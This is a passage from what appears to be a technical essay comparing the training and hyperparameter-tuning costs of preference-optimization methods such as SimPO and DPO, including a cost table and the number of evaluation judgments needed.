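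*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* points out that the chosen and rejected responses share a prompt, which the model processes twice unless the training code avoids this. With a 500-token prompt and two 250-token responses, a third of the 1,500 tokens are duplicates.

SimPO could use all of these changes too, so they don't cancel its advantage over DPO. But a developer who is short of time or memory can try them before giving up the reference model.

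### The cost of tuning

Developers rarely get good results from the first run, so the number of runs can matter more than the compute and memory each one uses. Meng and colleagues searched two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO, and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. They also searched four learning rates for every method. If they ran every combination, that makes 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO.

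This table estimates what such a search costs for five of their methods, in operations per token of the dataset. It assumes one pass per run and recomputed activations:

| Method | Reference model | Runs | Cost of the search | Cost with stored scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | no | 12 | $96N$ | |
| DPO | yes | 12 | $120N$ | $98N$ |
| ORPO | no | 16 | $128N$ | |
| SimPO | no | 48 | $384N$ | |
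| R-DPO | yes | 48 | $480N$ | $386N$ |

SimPO's search takes 3.2 times as much compute as DPO's, or 3.9 times if DPO uses stored scores. The compute for DPO's 12 runs would cover 15 SimPO runs, or 12 if DPO uses stored scores. The extra compute comes from SimPO's second setting, not from the missing reference model. R-DPO also has a second setting and takes just as much compute to tune. CPO has no reference model and no second setting to search, and it takes the least compute.

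Each run also produces a model to evaluate. Testing 48 models on AlpacaEval 2 requires paying for 38,640 judgments by GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 9,660 for 12 models. Checking every model for lost mathematical ability would take still more time.

Using SimPO's recommended settings reduces the hyperparameter search, but the best $\gamma$ fell outside the recommended range in both Mistral setups, and each of the four setups had a different best learning rate. Ahrabian and colleagues found that SimPO worked over a wider range of settings than DPO did, so a rough search may be enough to get a decent model.

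The hyperparameter search for DPO may also have been too small. The lowest $\beta$ that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01, over three times the value that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found best for Llama 3.1 8B. A fairer search would have included more values of $\beta$ for DPO. With stored scores, each would have taken as much compute as one more value of $\gamma$ for SimPO at a single $\beta$.
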